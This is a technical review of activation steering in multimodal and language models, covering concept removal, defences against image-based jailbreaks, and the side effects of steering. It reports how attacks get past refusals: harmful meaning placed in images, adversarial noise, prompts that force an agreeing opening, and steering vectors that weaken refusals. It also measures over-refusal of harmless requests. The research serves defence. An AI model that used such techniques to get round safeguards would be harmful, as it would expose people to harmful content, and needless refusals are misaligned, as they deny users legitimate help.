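For any input x, W′x equals (I − VVᵀ)(Wx), so the new weights have the same effect as projecting the output of W every time the model runs, with no added computation. Because this method changes the weights, it is closely related to activation steering but not an example of it.

The removed directions may capture associations the language model has learned, such as between forks and plates. These associations cause hallucinations, but they can also help a model recognise a real fork in a blurred photograph, so removing them could make the model miss some real objects.

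Tests of either method therefore need to count the real objects that a description leaves out. Suppose a model names eight real objects and two hallucinated ones before the edit, and only four objects, all real, after it. The share of hallucinated objects falls from 20% to zero, but the model also omits half of the real objects it named before.

### SAUCE: removing objects that are in the image

Li and colleagues aimed to stop generative models from recognising things that are present in an image, for example to protect privacy. Their method, SAUCE, edits the second-to-last layer of the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. For each model, they trained a sparse autoencoder on ImageNet with 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, which is 65,536 features for LLaVA and 81,920 for Llama. Training took 54 hours for LLaVA and 72 hours for Llama on one H100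 GPU, but each autoencoder can be reused for any number of concepts.

To find the features for a concept such as "bird", they compare images with and without birds. If m_i is the average strength of feature i on the bird images and n_i its average on the others, the feature's score is

S_i = m_i / (m₁ + m₂ + …) − n_i / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

A feature that accounts for 2% of all feature activity on bird images and 0.1% on other images scores 0.019. Using shares of activity prevents a feature from scoring highly just because all features fire more strongly on one set of images. SAUCE selects the features with the highest scores and multiplies their strengths by −0.5.

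Li and colleagues tested 60 concepts. Thirty were concrete (sports, and objects such as boats and necklaces) and 30 were abstract (colours, emotions and materials). Each concept had 200 images for selecting features and 50 for testing. The researchers asked the models to describe each image and to answer a direct question about it, such as whether it contained the object. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the descriptions mentioned the concept.

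The table compares SAUCE with preference optimisation, which fine-tunes the model to refuse questions about the unwanted concept. "Similar concepts kept" is the share of other concepts of the same kind, such as other objects, that the model still recognised. "Different concepts kept" is the share for concepts of other kinds. MME is a general test of vision-language models.

| Model, concepts and method | Forgotten in descriptions | Forgotten in direct questions | Similar concepts kept | Different concepts kept | MME |
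|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, concrete, SAUCE | 86.3% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 90.1% |
| LLaVA, concrete, fine-tuning | 74.6% | 77.9% | 84.7% | 90.5% | 89.5% |
| LLaVA, abstract, SAUCE | 83.1% | 87.4% | 82.7% | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| LLaVA, abstract, fine-tuning | 61.3% | 64.6% | 80.3% | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| Llama, concrete, SAUCE | 93.8% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 93.5% | 91.0% |
| Llama, concrete, fine-tuning | 78.0% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 87.1% | 91.4% |
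| Llama, abstract, SAUCE | 86.3% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 86.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama, abstract, fine-tuning | 62.5% | 65.7% | 82.2% | 88.3% | 93.1% |

SAUCE scored 12 to 25 points higher than fine-tuning on forgetting and kept more of the concepts similar to the target in all four cases. Fine-tuning kept slightly more of the different concepts when the target was abstract. Colours and materials may be harder to remove cleanly because they belong to many objects.

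SAUCE suppresses targets much more than other concepts, which is good evidence that it is selective. On LLaVA, 86.3% of descriptions omitted concrete targets, while the model lost at most 9.4% of similar concepts. General damage to the image encoder would affect both about equally. Something close to that happened when Li and colleagues moved LLaVA-1.5-7B's autoencoder to LLaVA-1.6-7B, which processes images at a higher resolution. The new model omitted 59.0% of the targets and lost 48.2% of similar concepts.

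However, the table omits the unedited models, so there is no baseline for the forgetting or the loss. A description may omit a necklace because the model described more important things instead. If LLaVA leaves out the target 40% of the time without editing, a forgetting score of 86.3% means SAUCE removed it in about 77% of the cases where LLaVA would have mentioned it. A model that recognises 90.6% of similar concepts after editing may have lost about 9 points or far fewer, depending on how many it recognised before.

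Li and colleagues also report no comparison with random features or with an unedited reconstruction from the autoencoder. The second comparison matters because they trained the autoencoders on only one image token per image, so the autoencoders may reconstruct the other tokens poorly.

SAUCE can suppress several concepts at once without retraining. When Li and colleagues did this in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average of the three retention measures fell by less than 5% for abstract concepts. The weights don't change, so switching the edit off brings the concepts back.

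In the examples, the models mostly replace the suppressed concept with something false. After the "bird" edit, LLaVA described a small bird with a red head on a branch as a large red and black cat on a surface. With "wooden" removed, a wooden boat was described as plastic. With "volleyball" removed, the player was described as holding a tennis ball on a tennis court. All of these count as successful forgetting because the judging instructions cover only whether the output mentions the target.

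Some edits also changed things they were not meant to. Removing "bird" replaced the branch with an unspecified surface, perhaps because many of the bird photographs used to select features also showed branches. Removing "green" turned the leaves yellow, but it also turned the red-headed bird brown and white. The paper's claim that all other concepts "remain unaffected" is therefore too strong.

In another example, the model described a fish as "a large odd-shaped object", which hides the fish without inventing something else. For privacy, a vague answer like this is usually better than a confident mistake. A more useful forgetting score would count vague answers, refusals and false answers separately.

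## Can steering block harmful answers without spoiling ordinary use?

In tests on open models, steering can cut the attack success rate from about half to a tenth or less, often with little change in general accuracy. But it also makes models refuse more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and one model lost a quarter of its correct answers on exam questions. Three of the four methods covered here make the model refuse, and the fourth tries to remove harmful concepts from the activations.

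### Why images weaken refusals

A model that refuses a harmful written request will often comply when the harmful part is in an image. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) showed this with HADES, a set of harmful images paired with requests. Five recent models refused 77% to 97% of openly harmful requests, but only 17% to 65% of neutrally worded requests whose harmful meaning came from the image. Developers train refusals mostly on text, since unsafe examples that include images are harder to collect.

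Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, looked for the cause in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They asked "How can I make the item in the image?" about 100 photographs of harmless objects, such as chairs, and 100 of dangerous ones, such as firearms. They then measured how well the last input token's activation separated the two groups:

J = δᵀ(Σ₁ + Σ₂ + εI)⁻¹δ

Here δ is the difference between the group means, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, and ε is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. J was low, and so was the attention from the text tokens to the patches that showed the object. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt changed neither. Adding a one-sentence description of the image raised both, and adding the safety instruction as well raised J further.

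Park and colleagues conclude that the model gives too little attention to the dangerous part of the image. Their experiment doesn't isolate attention, though, because the description also names the dangerous object, which can directly trigger refusals learned from text. The image still contributed something, since J fell when they removed it and kept the description. A stricter test would increase attention to the object's patches without adding any text.

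### Computing a refusal direction

To find a refusal direction, D'Incà and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful text requests and 100 harmless ones. They kept the harmful requests the model refused and the harmless ones it answered, and took the activation at the last token before the answer. The refusal direction v is the mean activation for the refused requests minus the mean for the answered ones.

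Every refused request in this comparison is also harmful, so v may mix the model's recognition of harm with its tendency to refuse. The method also depends on the model refusing often enough. LLaVA-1.5-13B refused only 33 of the 100 harmful requests, yet a direction computed from those 33 raised its refusal rate by 28 and 32 percentage points on two sets of harmful images.

### Risk-adaptive steering

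Park and colleagues' method, MoRAS, sets both the direction and the strength separately for each query. The model first describes the image in one sentence, reading out any text in it. The method then adds this description and a safety instruction to the query, and the model generates the first three tokens of a trial answer. MoRAS compares these with how the model typically begins a refusal:

S = cos(y₁ + 0.3y₂ + 0.09y₃, p₁ + 0.3p₂ + 0.09p₃)

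Each y is the model's probability distribution over possible tokens at that position. Each p is the distribution obtained from the average activation over 50 harmful text requests. A sigmoid function turns the similarity S into a risk score between 0 and 1:

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(S − S₀)))

S₀ is the average similarity over 100 calibration examples, and a is set so that the risk r is about 0.99 when the similarity S is 1. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, S₀ is 0.712 and a is 15.955, so a similarity of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.03.

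The model then answers the original query, without the description or the safety instruction. During the first three tokens, MoRAS edits the last layer's activation h:

h′ = h + r(m − h) = (1 − r)h + rm

where m is the average refusal activation for that token position. At r = 0 nothing changes. At r = 1 the edit replaces the activation entirely, and the answer opens like an average refusal whatever the question was. MoRAS therefore works much like a detector of harmful queries that also supplies the first words of a refusal.

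Most earlier methods add the same refusal vector to every input. Suppose that activations average (0, 0) for harmless text and (2, 1) for refusals, and that a harmful image query has activation (5, −3). Adding the global vector (2, 1) gives (7, −2), which is farther from the refusal average than the original activation was. MoRAS instead uses the vector (2, 1) − (5, −3) = (−3, 4) for this query, which moves the activation to the refusal average.

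On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Park and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 13.1% at layer 14 and 8.3% at the last layer with their vector, compared with 36.6% and 25.9% with a global one. These averages appear to come from adding up five test results and dividing by four. The correct figures are 10.5% and 6.6% with their vector and 29.2% and 20.7% with the global one, so the advantage remains large. Park and colleagues didn't match the two edits in size, so some of the advantage may come from moving activations the right distance as well as in a better direction.

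The next table compares defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Attack success is the simple average over five sets of attacks, including harmful words in images, mixed images and images with optimised noise. MM-Vet is a general test of 218 questions about images. XSTest and OR-Bench contain harmless text requests that look harmful, and the table gives the share refused. ETA checks and revises finished answers. AutoSteer trains a detector and steers when an input's risk passes a threshold. ASTRA, a 2025 method by Wang, Wang and Zhang, derives harmful directions from adversarial images and projects them out while the model writes.

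| Defence | Attack success | MM-Vet score | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 30.5 | 4.0% | 23.4% |
| Safety instruction | 29.6% | 29.5 | 46.0% | 72.6% |
| ETA | 14.0% | 30.4 | 15.6% | 35.9% |
| AutoSteer | 27.9% | 29.3 | 62.4% | 89.3% |
| ASTRA | 29.0% | 29.0 | 5.4% | 24.2% |
| MoRAS | 6.7% | 30.5 | 7.2% | 27.7% |

MoRAS blocks the most attacks and adds 3 to 4 percentage points of over-refusal. AutoSteer refuses most of the harmless requests in XSTest, yet its MM-Vet score falls by only 1.2 points, so a general benchmark can miss severe over-refusal. XSTest and OR-Bench contain no images, so they can't be used to test whether MoRAS refuses harmless questions about images, such as a question about a photograph of a kitchen knife.

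The steering strength r must vary with the query to preserve ordinary use. With r fixed at 0.5 for every input, attack success was 9.7%, but the MM-Vet score fell to 23.9. With r fixed at 0.75, attack success was 2.8%, but the MM-Vet score fell to 6.2 and accuracy on a set of science questions dropped from 69.5% to 3.0%.

In another comparison, little of the protection came from steering itself. When the model simply answered the rewritten query, with its image description and safety instruction, attack success on the three sets that Park and colleagues tested was 7.1%, 2.8% and 3.5%. With the full method, it was 7.6%, 2.8% and 2.6%. Steering did improve ordinary performance, raising the MM-Vet score from 28.6 with the rewritten query alone to 30.5 with the full method.

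Results were similar on four other models, including a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Average attack success fell from 21–45% to 1–4%, and MM-Vet scores fell by 0.3 to 2.0 points. The largest drop was in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, whose score on knowledge questions fell from 41.5 to 35.6.

The protection is weaker when the attacker also tries to control how the answer begins. On MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmless-sounding requests paired with harmful images, attack success against MoRAS on LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 2.6% to 28.9% when the request told the model to begin by agreeing. MoRAS still had the lowest rate of the seven defences tested this way, but the rate without any defence was only 44.2%, so MoRAS had lost most of its advantage over an undefended model.

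### Reusing refusal directions from text

D'Incà and colleagues asked whether a direction computed from text alone could make a model refuse harmful images. They first amplified whatever part of the activation already lay along the direction:

h′ = h + α(h · u)u

Here u is v rescaled to length 1, and α scales the addition. In the test, models were asked to caption the images in ViSU, which has 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images. With steering at most layers, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the direction carries over from text to some extent. But at layer 10 of Gemma3 4B, steering also made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe images.

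The reason is that image inputs share a component that points towards refusal, whatever the image shows. Suppose this component adds 3 to every image's position along u, while harmful content adds 1 and harmless content subtracts 1. A harmful image is then at 4 and a harmless one at 2, and because both are positive, the formula pushes both towards refusal. The unsteered model hardly ever refuses the harmless image, so a value of 2 evidently doesn't mean the same for an image as it would for text.

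Their method, MARS, estimates the shared component by averaging activations over 128 images of random colours, which contain nothing harmful or harmless. Subtracting this average, here 3, puts the harmful image at 1 and the harmless one at −1. MARS then steers only the inputs with a positive value:

h′ = h + ρu if (h − c) · u > 0, otherwise h′ = h

where c is the average for the coloured images. The step length ρ is the distance from the centred activation h − c to the nearer of two averages computed from text, one for refused requests and one for answered ones. D'Incà and colleagues write the formula with an adaptive strength, but that strength is ρ divided by (h − c) · u, and it multiplies (h − c) · u, so the two cancel. An input that is barely on the refusal side gets a full step, and the method has no equivalent of MoRAS's graded risk score.

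MARS chooses one layer per model using only text examples, and applies the edit to the input and the first generated token. The HADES column in the next table gives the share of answers that another model, Llama Guard, did not classify as safe. This is the closest measure here to an attack success rate. MMMU is a set of college-level questions with images. Each cell gives the result before and after steering.

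| Model | Safe images refused | Unsafe images refused | Unsafe answers on HADES | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 4B | 0.1% → 1.3% | 18.2% → 43.3% | 62.6% → 17.9% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% → 7.3% | 0.2% → 68.1% | 59.0% → 2.4% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5% → 10.3% | 11.2% → 70.4% | 37.4% → 20.2% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% → 2.2% | 14.2% → 78.5% | 8.0% → 0.4% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
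| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% → 0.6% | 22.9% → 51.1% | 8.8% → 0.2% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

The abstract's claim that MARS preserves utility, meaning performance on ordinary tasks, holds for four of the five models. The exception, Qwen3.5, lost 12.6 points on MMMU, a quarter of its correct answers, and 11.1 points on a harder version of the test. D'Incà and colleagues attribute this to "modest over-refusal", but the model refused to caption only 0.6% of safe images, so the captioning test did not detect whatever caused the loss.

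Captioning is also an imperfect test of harm. A content moderator or a blind user may need a description of a violent photograph, so a higher refusal rate on unsafe images is not always an improvement.

Refusal rates have another weakness, because D'Incà and colleagues count any answer containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. On HADES, the steered InternVL3.5 refused 88.3% of requests by this measure, but Llama Guard rated only 79.8% of its answers safe. At least 8.5% of its answers therefore contained a refusal phrase but were rated unsafe. Either these answers gave harmful content after the apology, or Llama Guard misclassified them.

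Removing one part of the method at a time shows that centring matters most for safe inputs. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images and InternVL3.5 refused 63.9%. In Qwen3-VL, centring lowered refusals of safe images from 14.8% to 2.2%, but also those of unsafe images from 97.9% to 78.5%. Eight coloured images worked almost as well as 128. Steering every layer instead of one lowered InternVL3.5's accuracy on the harder version of MMMU from 36.5% to 18.0%.

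The same text-derived directions had mixed success on harmful videos paired with harmless-sounding requests. Qwen3-VL's refusal rate rose from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL3.5's rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%.

### Leaving harmless activations unchanged

MARS relies on a test of each input to decide whether to steer. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, try to make the edit itself vanish on harmless inputs. Their method, NullSteer, applies

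h′ = h + λMPh

at one layer of the language model. P is a projection, M is a learned matrix that turns what remains into a push towards refusal, and λ is the steering strength, which scales the addition.

To compute P, they collect activations h₁, …, hₙ from harmless queries as the columns of a matrix H. The null space, in their sense, consists of every vector x that is at right angles to all of these activations, so that xᵀH = 0. They find it from the matrix HHᵀ, whose size does not grow with the number of examples. The two have the same null space because

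xᵀHHᵀx = ‖Hᵀx‖²

which is zero only when Hᵀx = 0. If the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span this space, then P = UUᵀ.

Now take any activation that is a combination of the sampled harmless ones:

h = c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … + cₙhₙ

Every column of U is orthogonal to every hᵢ, so Uᵀhᵢ = 0 and therefore Ph = 0 for any activation h in this subspace. The added term λMPh is then zero for any M and λ, so steering leaves h unchanged (h′ = h).

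A new harmless query may fall partly outside it. In that case, h = s + e, where s lies inside the subspace and e is at right angles to it. P deletes s and keeps e, so

h′ = h + λMe

The activation changes in proportion to e, by at most λ‖M‖‖e‖, where ‖M‖ is the most that M can stretch any vector. For example, suppose the harmless samples are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A harmless query at (3, 2, 0) does not move, but a harmless query at (3, 2, 0.5) moves one eighth as far as a harmful one at (3, 2, 4), in the same direction. NullSteer has no separate check to prevent the smaller move.

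So the guarantee depends on how well a few samples represent all harmless use. Zhu and colleagues found that general accuracy stopped improving at around eight harmless activations. Eight activations span at most eight of the 5,120 dimensions in LLaVA-1.5-13B's language model. Those dimensions may capture much of what all inputs have in common, but they can't cover everything that distinguishes one harmless question from another. Zhu and colleagues also treat directions along which the samples vary very little as part of the null space, so steering may slightly change even the sampled activations.

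They choose M by minimising

‖MX − R‖² + a‖MP‖² + b‖MX − V‖²

where X = PH_m contains the projected activations of harmful queries and R contains activations from refusals. The columns of V show how each harmful query's activation changes when the most influential image tokens are masked, and a and b set the weight of each term. Setting the derivative to zero gives

M = (R + bV)Xᵀ[(1 + b)XXᵀ + aP]⁺

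where ⁺ is the pseudoinverse. The solution printed in the paper has XXᵀ + (a + b)P inside the brackets, which does not minimise this objective. The last term also seems to have the wrong sign. Zhu and colleagues say that it suppresses the harmful directions in V, but as printed it makes the added vector resemble them. Neither problem affects the protection of harmless activations, which depends only on P.

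NullSteer was tested mainly against images with optimised noise. The table shows attack success averaged over four noise levels. The XSTest score is a utility score, so higher is better.

| Model | Attack success: none | ASTRA | NullSteer | MM-Vet: none → NullSteer | XSTest score: none → NullSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 48.6% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 19.4 → 21.1 | 87.6 → 87.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 71.5% | 11.2% | 9.5% | 49.1 → 49.0 | 73.6 → 74.5 |
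| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 54.3% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 32.6 → 31.2 | 98.0 → 98.8 |

The model resists far more attacks with NullSteer than with no defence, and shows no sign of refusing more harmless requests. NullSteer's lead over ASTRA is only about two percentage points, or roughly two of the 110 test prompts. If steering left every harmless activation unchanged, it would affect scores on ordinary tasks only through random variation in the generated text. MM-Vet scores moved by up to 1.7 points, which could be due to that variation or to harmless inputs outside the protected subspace.

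The defence is weaker against an attacker who knows how it works. When Zhu and colleagues optimised the noise against the defended MiniGPT-4, attack success at one noise level was 19.3%, compared with 13.6% for noise made without knowledge of the defence and 49.1% with no defence. The defence also works unevenly against other kinds of attack. For harmful pictures combined with written words, it reduced attack success on Qwen2-VL only from 61.3% to 38.5%.

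### Suppressing harmful concepts from a dictionary

The methods so far use a direction for refusal. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*, instead break each activation down into named concepts and suppress the harmful ones. Their method, DACO, starts from 15,661 concepts in WordNet, a lexical database of English. They searched a collection of captioned images for good examples of each concept and used more than 400,000 in total.

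A good example has to match the concept in both its caption and its image, so the method ranks image-caption pairs by the product of the two similarities. A pair with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same average as one with 0.5 and 0.5, but it ranks lower because its product is 0.09 rather than 0.25. The concept's direction is the mean activation over the best matches minus the mean over an equal number of poor ones. A stronger model then labels each concept as desirable or undesirable.

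Given an activation z and a matrix D with the concept directions as its columns, the dictionary version of the method finds the coefficients c that minimise

‖z − Dc‖² + λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + …) + τ(c₁² + c₂² + …)

As in the training of a sparse autoencoder, the second term keeps most coefficients at zero. The edit then subtracts the undesirable part:

z′ = z − (sum of cᵢdᵢ over the undesirable concepts)

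Decomposition can preserve harmless concepts better than the projection described earlier. Suppose an undesirable concept has direction (1, 0), a harmless one has direction (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (1.6, 1.2), twice the harmless direction. Projecting out the undesirable direction would leave (0, 1.2), removing most of the harmless concept. Decomposition can represent the activation using the harmless concept alone, so the undesirable concept's coefficient is zero and nothing is removed. But it can also remove too little, by attributing part of a harmful activation to a similar harmless concept.

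The full version of DACO trains a sparse autoencoder, using the dictionary's concept directions as starting values for its features. After training, Luo and colleagues label the features by comparing them with the average desirable and undesirable concept directions. While the model runs, DACO strengthens the desirable features and weakens the undesirable ones.

The table compares no steering, dictionary removal and full DACO, in that order. A single judge model, Qwen3Guard, scores the safety of the answers from 0 to 1. These scores are not attack success rates. JailBreakV is another set of attacks that combine text and images.

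| Model | Safety on MM-SafetyBench | Safety on JailBreakV | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.652 / 0.840 / 0.984 | 0.543 / 0.752 / 0.841 | 54.6% / 49.6% / 52.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 0.669 / 0.954 / 0.995 | 0.203 / 0.690 / 0.803 | 34.6% / 32.6% / 33.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.719 / 0.983 / 0.987 | 0.649 / 0.926 / 0.970 | 66.3% / 59.5% / 62.0% |

Full DACO is safer than dictionary removal in every case and lowers accuracy less. It still lowers MMMU accuracy by 1.5 to 4.3 points, which is more than the paper's claim of maintained capabilities suggests. A safety instruction in the prompt lowers it by about the same amount, 1.8 to 3.4 points, and gives much less protection.

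The choice of judge affects safety scores most for the unsteered models. On MM-SafetyBench, Qwen3Guard gave Qwen2.5-VL's unsteered answers a safety score of 0.652, while a second judge gave them 0.442. With DACO, the two scores were 0.984 and 0.990.

The main comparison measures fluency and general accuracy but not over-refusal. Counting refusals may also be the wrong test for this method, because in the paper's main example the steered model responds to a request for help with a fraudulent website by explaining the harm and suggesting a legitimate project. A fair test would also check whether answers to harmless questions about sensitive subjects become vague or incomplete. For example, if "knife" were labelled an undesirable concept, steering could also weaken that concept in a question about cooking.

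### Which of these methods works best?

The four papers mostly use different models, attacks and measures. Even when two papers share a model and benchmark, their results may not be comparable. Without steering, InternVL3.5 8B scored 51.3% on MMMU in D'Incà and colleagues' experiments and 66.3% in Luo and colleagues' experiments. This 15-point gap is larger than any accuracy loss reported for either method.

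The MoRAS and NullSteer papers share one test, which runs LLaVA-1.5-13B on the part of MM-SafetyBench that combines harmful pictures with written words. Park and colleagues report that MoRAS cut attack success from 41.0% to 2.2%, and Zhu and colleagues report that NullSteer cut it from 55.0% to 24.0%. They used different judges, which may explain the different starting points, but both also tested ASTRA and got similar attack success rates, 22.9% and 25.0%. This suggests that MoRAS is stronger on this test. It has an advantage here because it asks the model to read out any text in the image, while Zhu and colleagues computed NullSteer's edit from images with optimised noise.

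### Do safety and usefulness conflict?

*Two Birds, One Projection* (2026) claims that safety and utility need not conflict. The results above often support this if it means that a defence can block attacks without lowering scores on general benchmarks. MoRAS left every general score of LLaVA-1.5-7B unchanged, and MARS changed MMMU accuracy by at most 0.1 points in four of five models.

Steering can make a model safer and more accurate at the same time. D'Incà and colleagues also tested AdaSteer, an earlier method that uses only text to find its steering directions. On Qwen3.5, AdaSteer reduced unsafe answers on HADES from 8.8% to 1.4% and raised accuracy on the harder version of MMMU from 35.6% to 41.0%. MARS reduced unsafe answers slightly further on the same model but lowered accuracy to 24.5%. AdaSteer's success on Qwen3.5 does not extend to every model, however, since it raised unsafe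 answers on Gemma3 from 62.6% to 67.1%.

General benchmarks are also a lenient test of whether steering spoils ordinary use, because few of their questions resemble harmful requests. With MARS, InternVL3.5's MMMU accuracy was unchanged, but its refusal rate on safe images rose from 0.5% to 10.3%. If harmless and harmful requests overlap in their risk scores, lowering the detector's threshold blocks more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests. A better detector reduces the overlap, which is how MoRAS can block more attacks than a fixed steering strength while refusing fewer harmless requests. Even so, its over-refusal on text rose by 3.2 points on XSTest and 4.3 on OR-Bench.

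How much this matters depends on the mix of requests. If LLaVA-1.5-7B received 10,000 requests, including 10 attacks and 500 harmless requests that looked suspicious, MoRAS would prevent about 4 harmful answers and cause 16 to 22 extra refusals, at the rates Park and colleagues measured. That would be worthwhile if the harmful answers could seriously injure someone, but not if they would only be rude.

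Even with a perfect detector, some conflict between blocking harmful answers and preserving ordinary use would remain. A burglar and a locksmith's customer can send the same photograph of a lock with the same question. The model's activations are then identical, so any steering rule that depends only on those activations will apply the same steering to both requests.

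## When does suppression fail to carry over, or do harm elsewhere?

A steering vector that works well on average can still fail on many individual inputs, and it can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. It also works only while it is being applied. Most of the evidence on reliability and side effects comes from language models, so it is unclear how well these findings apply to images.

### Inputs on which steering backfires

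Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering vectors on sets of multiple-choice questions, with each set about one behaviour. For each question, they measured how the gap between the model's scores for the two answers changed with the steering strength, which multiplies the added vector. In many sets, the gap moved the wrong way for almost half of the questions, which they call anti-steerable.

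An average can hide the questions on which a steering vector has the opposite of its intended effect. If a vector raises the gap by 2 on 60% of questions and lowers it by 1 on the other 40%, the average change is +0.8, which looks like a success.

This is partly because models are biased towards certain answer tokens, such as "A" or "Yes", even when the training examples are balanced. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that the two models in the 2024 study, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 14B Chat, were hard to steer on much the same behaviours. The behaviour and examples chosen therefore seem to matter more than the model.

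The closest test on images is by Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*. They worked with LLaVA-1.5 and POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. For each training question X, they appended the right answer and then a wrong one, and subtracted the activations:

z(X) = h(X, right answer) − h(X, wrong answer)

Adding the average of these vectors to every input gave slightly lower accuracy than no steering. A small network was then trained to predict z(X) from the activation at the end of the question, so that each input got its own vector. The table shows accuracy on three versions of the test, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen.

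| Steering | Random objects | Popular objects | Misleading objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 80.2% | 77.0% |
| Random vector | 83.7% | 80.1% | 71.2% |
| Average vector | 83.5% | 78.4% | 76.2% |
| Predicted vector | 87.7% | 83.8% | 79.2% |

With about 600 test questions per version, the average vector reduced the number of correct answers by only 4 to 11, which could be chance, but it clearly didn't help. Parekh and colleagues think this is because the vectors vary with the object in the question. A simpler explanation may be that the vectors cancel out when averaged. Half of the right answers are "yes" and half are "no", so if z(X) mostly captures the difference between those two words, it points in opposite directions for the two halves and the average is close to zero. In that case, the network is partly a classifier of the right answer, trained on 70% of the same benchmark.

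All but one of the F1 scores reported alongside these accuracies equal 2a/(1 + a), where a is the accuracy, so they add no information about whether the model gained by inventing fewer objects or by recognising more real ones. The caption results measure the two separately. On 500 photographs, the predicted vectors lowered both measures of invented objects by about one point and raised the share of real objects mentioned from 71.2% to 73.5%. None of these figures shows how many individual answers steering made worse.

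A second test required LLaVA to decline illegal requests but refer people with legal, financial or medical questions to an expert. The predicted vectors cut the average unsafe score from 0.276 to 0.082 and raised referrals from 25.0% to 39.5%. A vector built only from examples of declining did nearly as well on safety (0.089) but raised referrals only to 27.6%. The referral figures are consistent with 76 test questions, so the gain from 27.6% to 39.5% is about nine answers. A random vector lowered the unsafe score to 0.183, almost half the reduction the predicted vectors achieved, so a good part of the safety gain didn't depend on the vector's direction.

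Other researchers vary the layer or the strength for each input. *Where to Steer* (2026) predicts the best layer for each prompt. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (Becker, Chu and Lao, 2026) sets the strength from the similarity between the prompt and the steering vector. Both papers study language models. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of steering reliability, chooses one strength for each method on separate data and uses it for both the ordinary and harder tests.

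Some vectors carry over to new conditions. *TRAPSBench* (2026) used one prompt to extract a direction from Qwen3-VL-8B for declining unanswerable questions about videos, and the direction still worked under another prompt. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) studied a navigation model that sometimes reasons before it acts. Changing the visual conditions lowered its frequency of reasoning from 12% to 3%. Steering with a mean vector raised it to 20% at strength 0.5 and 100% at strength 4, while random vectors never raised it above 3%. Both experiments made a behaviour more common, so they leave open whether suppressing a visual concept would be as robust.

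### Side effects on safety

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four language models to refuse fewer harmless requests. They compared five ways of finding the steering vector, each designed to preserve refusals of harmful requests. Most did this by including such refusals in the training examples. They then tested the models on plain harmful requests and on 2,500 prompts that combined harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around refusals.

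The table shows results before and after steering with the mean difference.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe answers to harmful requests | Safe answers under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

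Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 percentage points. A test with only plain harmful requests would have missed most of this damage. (The "35%-55%" drop that Goyal and Daumé report for Llama-3.1-8B is relative to its starting value.) One method removes the steering vector's component along the model's direction for genuine refusals, but safety still fell by 9 to 25 points under that method.

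Their explanation is that a successful jailbreak makes the model represent a harmful request as harmless. In a plot of Qwen2.5-7B's activations, harmful requests with jailbreaks lay close to harmless ones. A vector that pushes the model to answer harmless requests then also pushes it to answer jailbroken harmful ones.

Steering vectors can also change refusals when they are meant to change other traits. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They steered six language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests, with and without two simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50. Without jailbreaks the change was usually below 15 points, but in the paper's main example,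 a self-awareness vector raised the rate on Qwen2.5-14B from 4% to 42%, and to 80% when combined with a jailbreak.

They trace this to overlap with the refusal direction. If r is that direction, rescaled to length 1, then adding mv to an activation h changes its component along r to

r · (h + mv) = r · h + m(r · v)

A vector for self-awareness that happens to point away from r therefore also makes refusal less likely. In five of the six models, the cosine similarity between v and r correlated at −0.92 to −0.95 with the vector's effect on attack success under one of the jailbreaks. The smallest model showed no such correlation. The correlations are strong but based on few vectors, about nine per model judging by the reported p-value.

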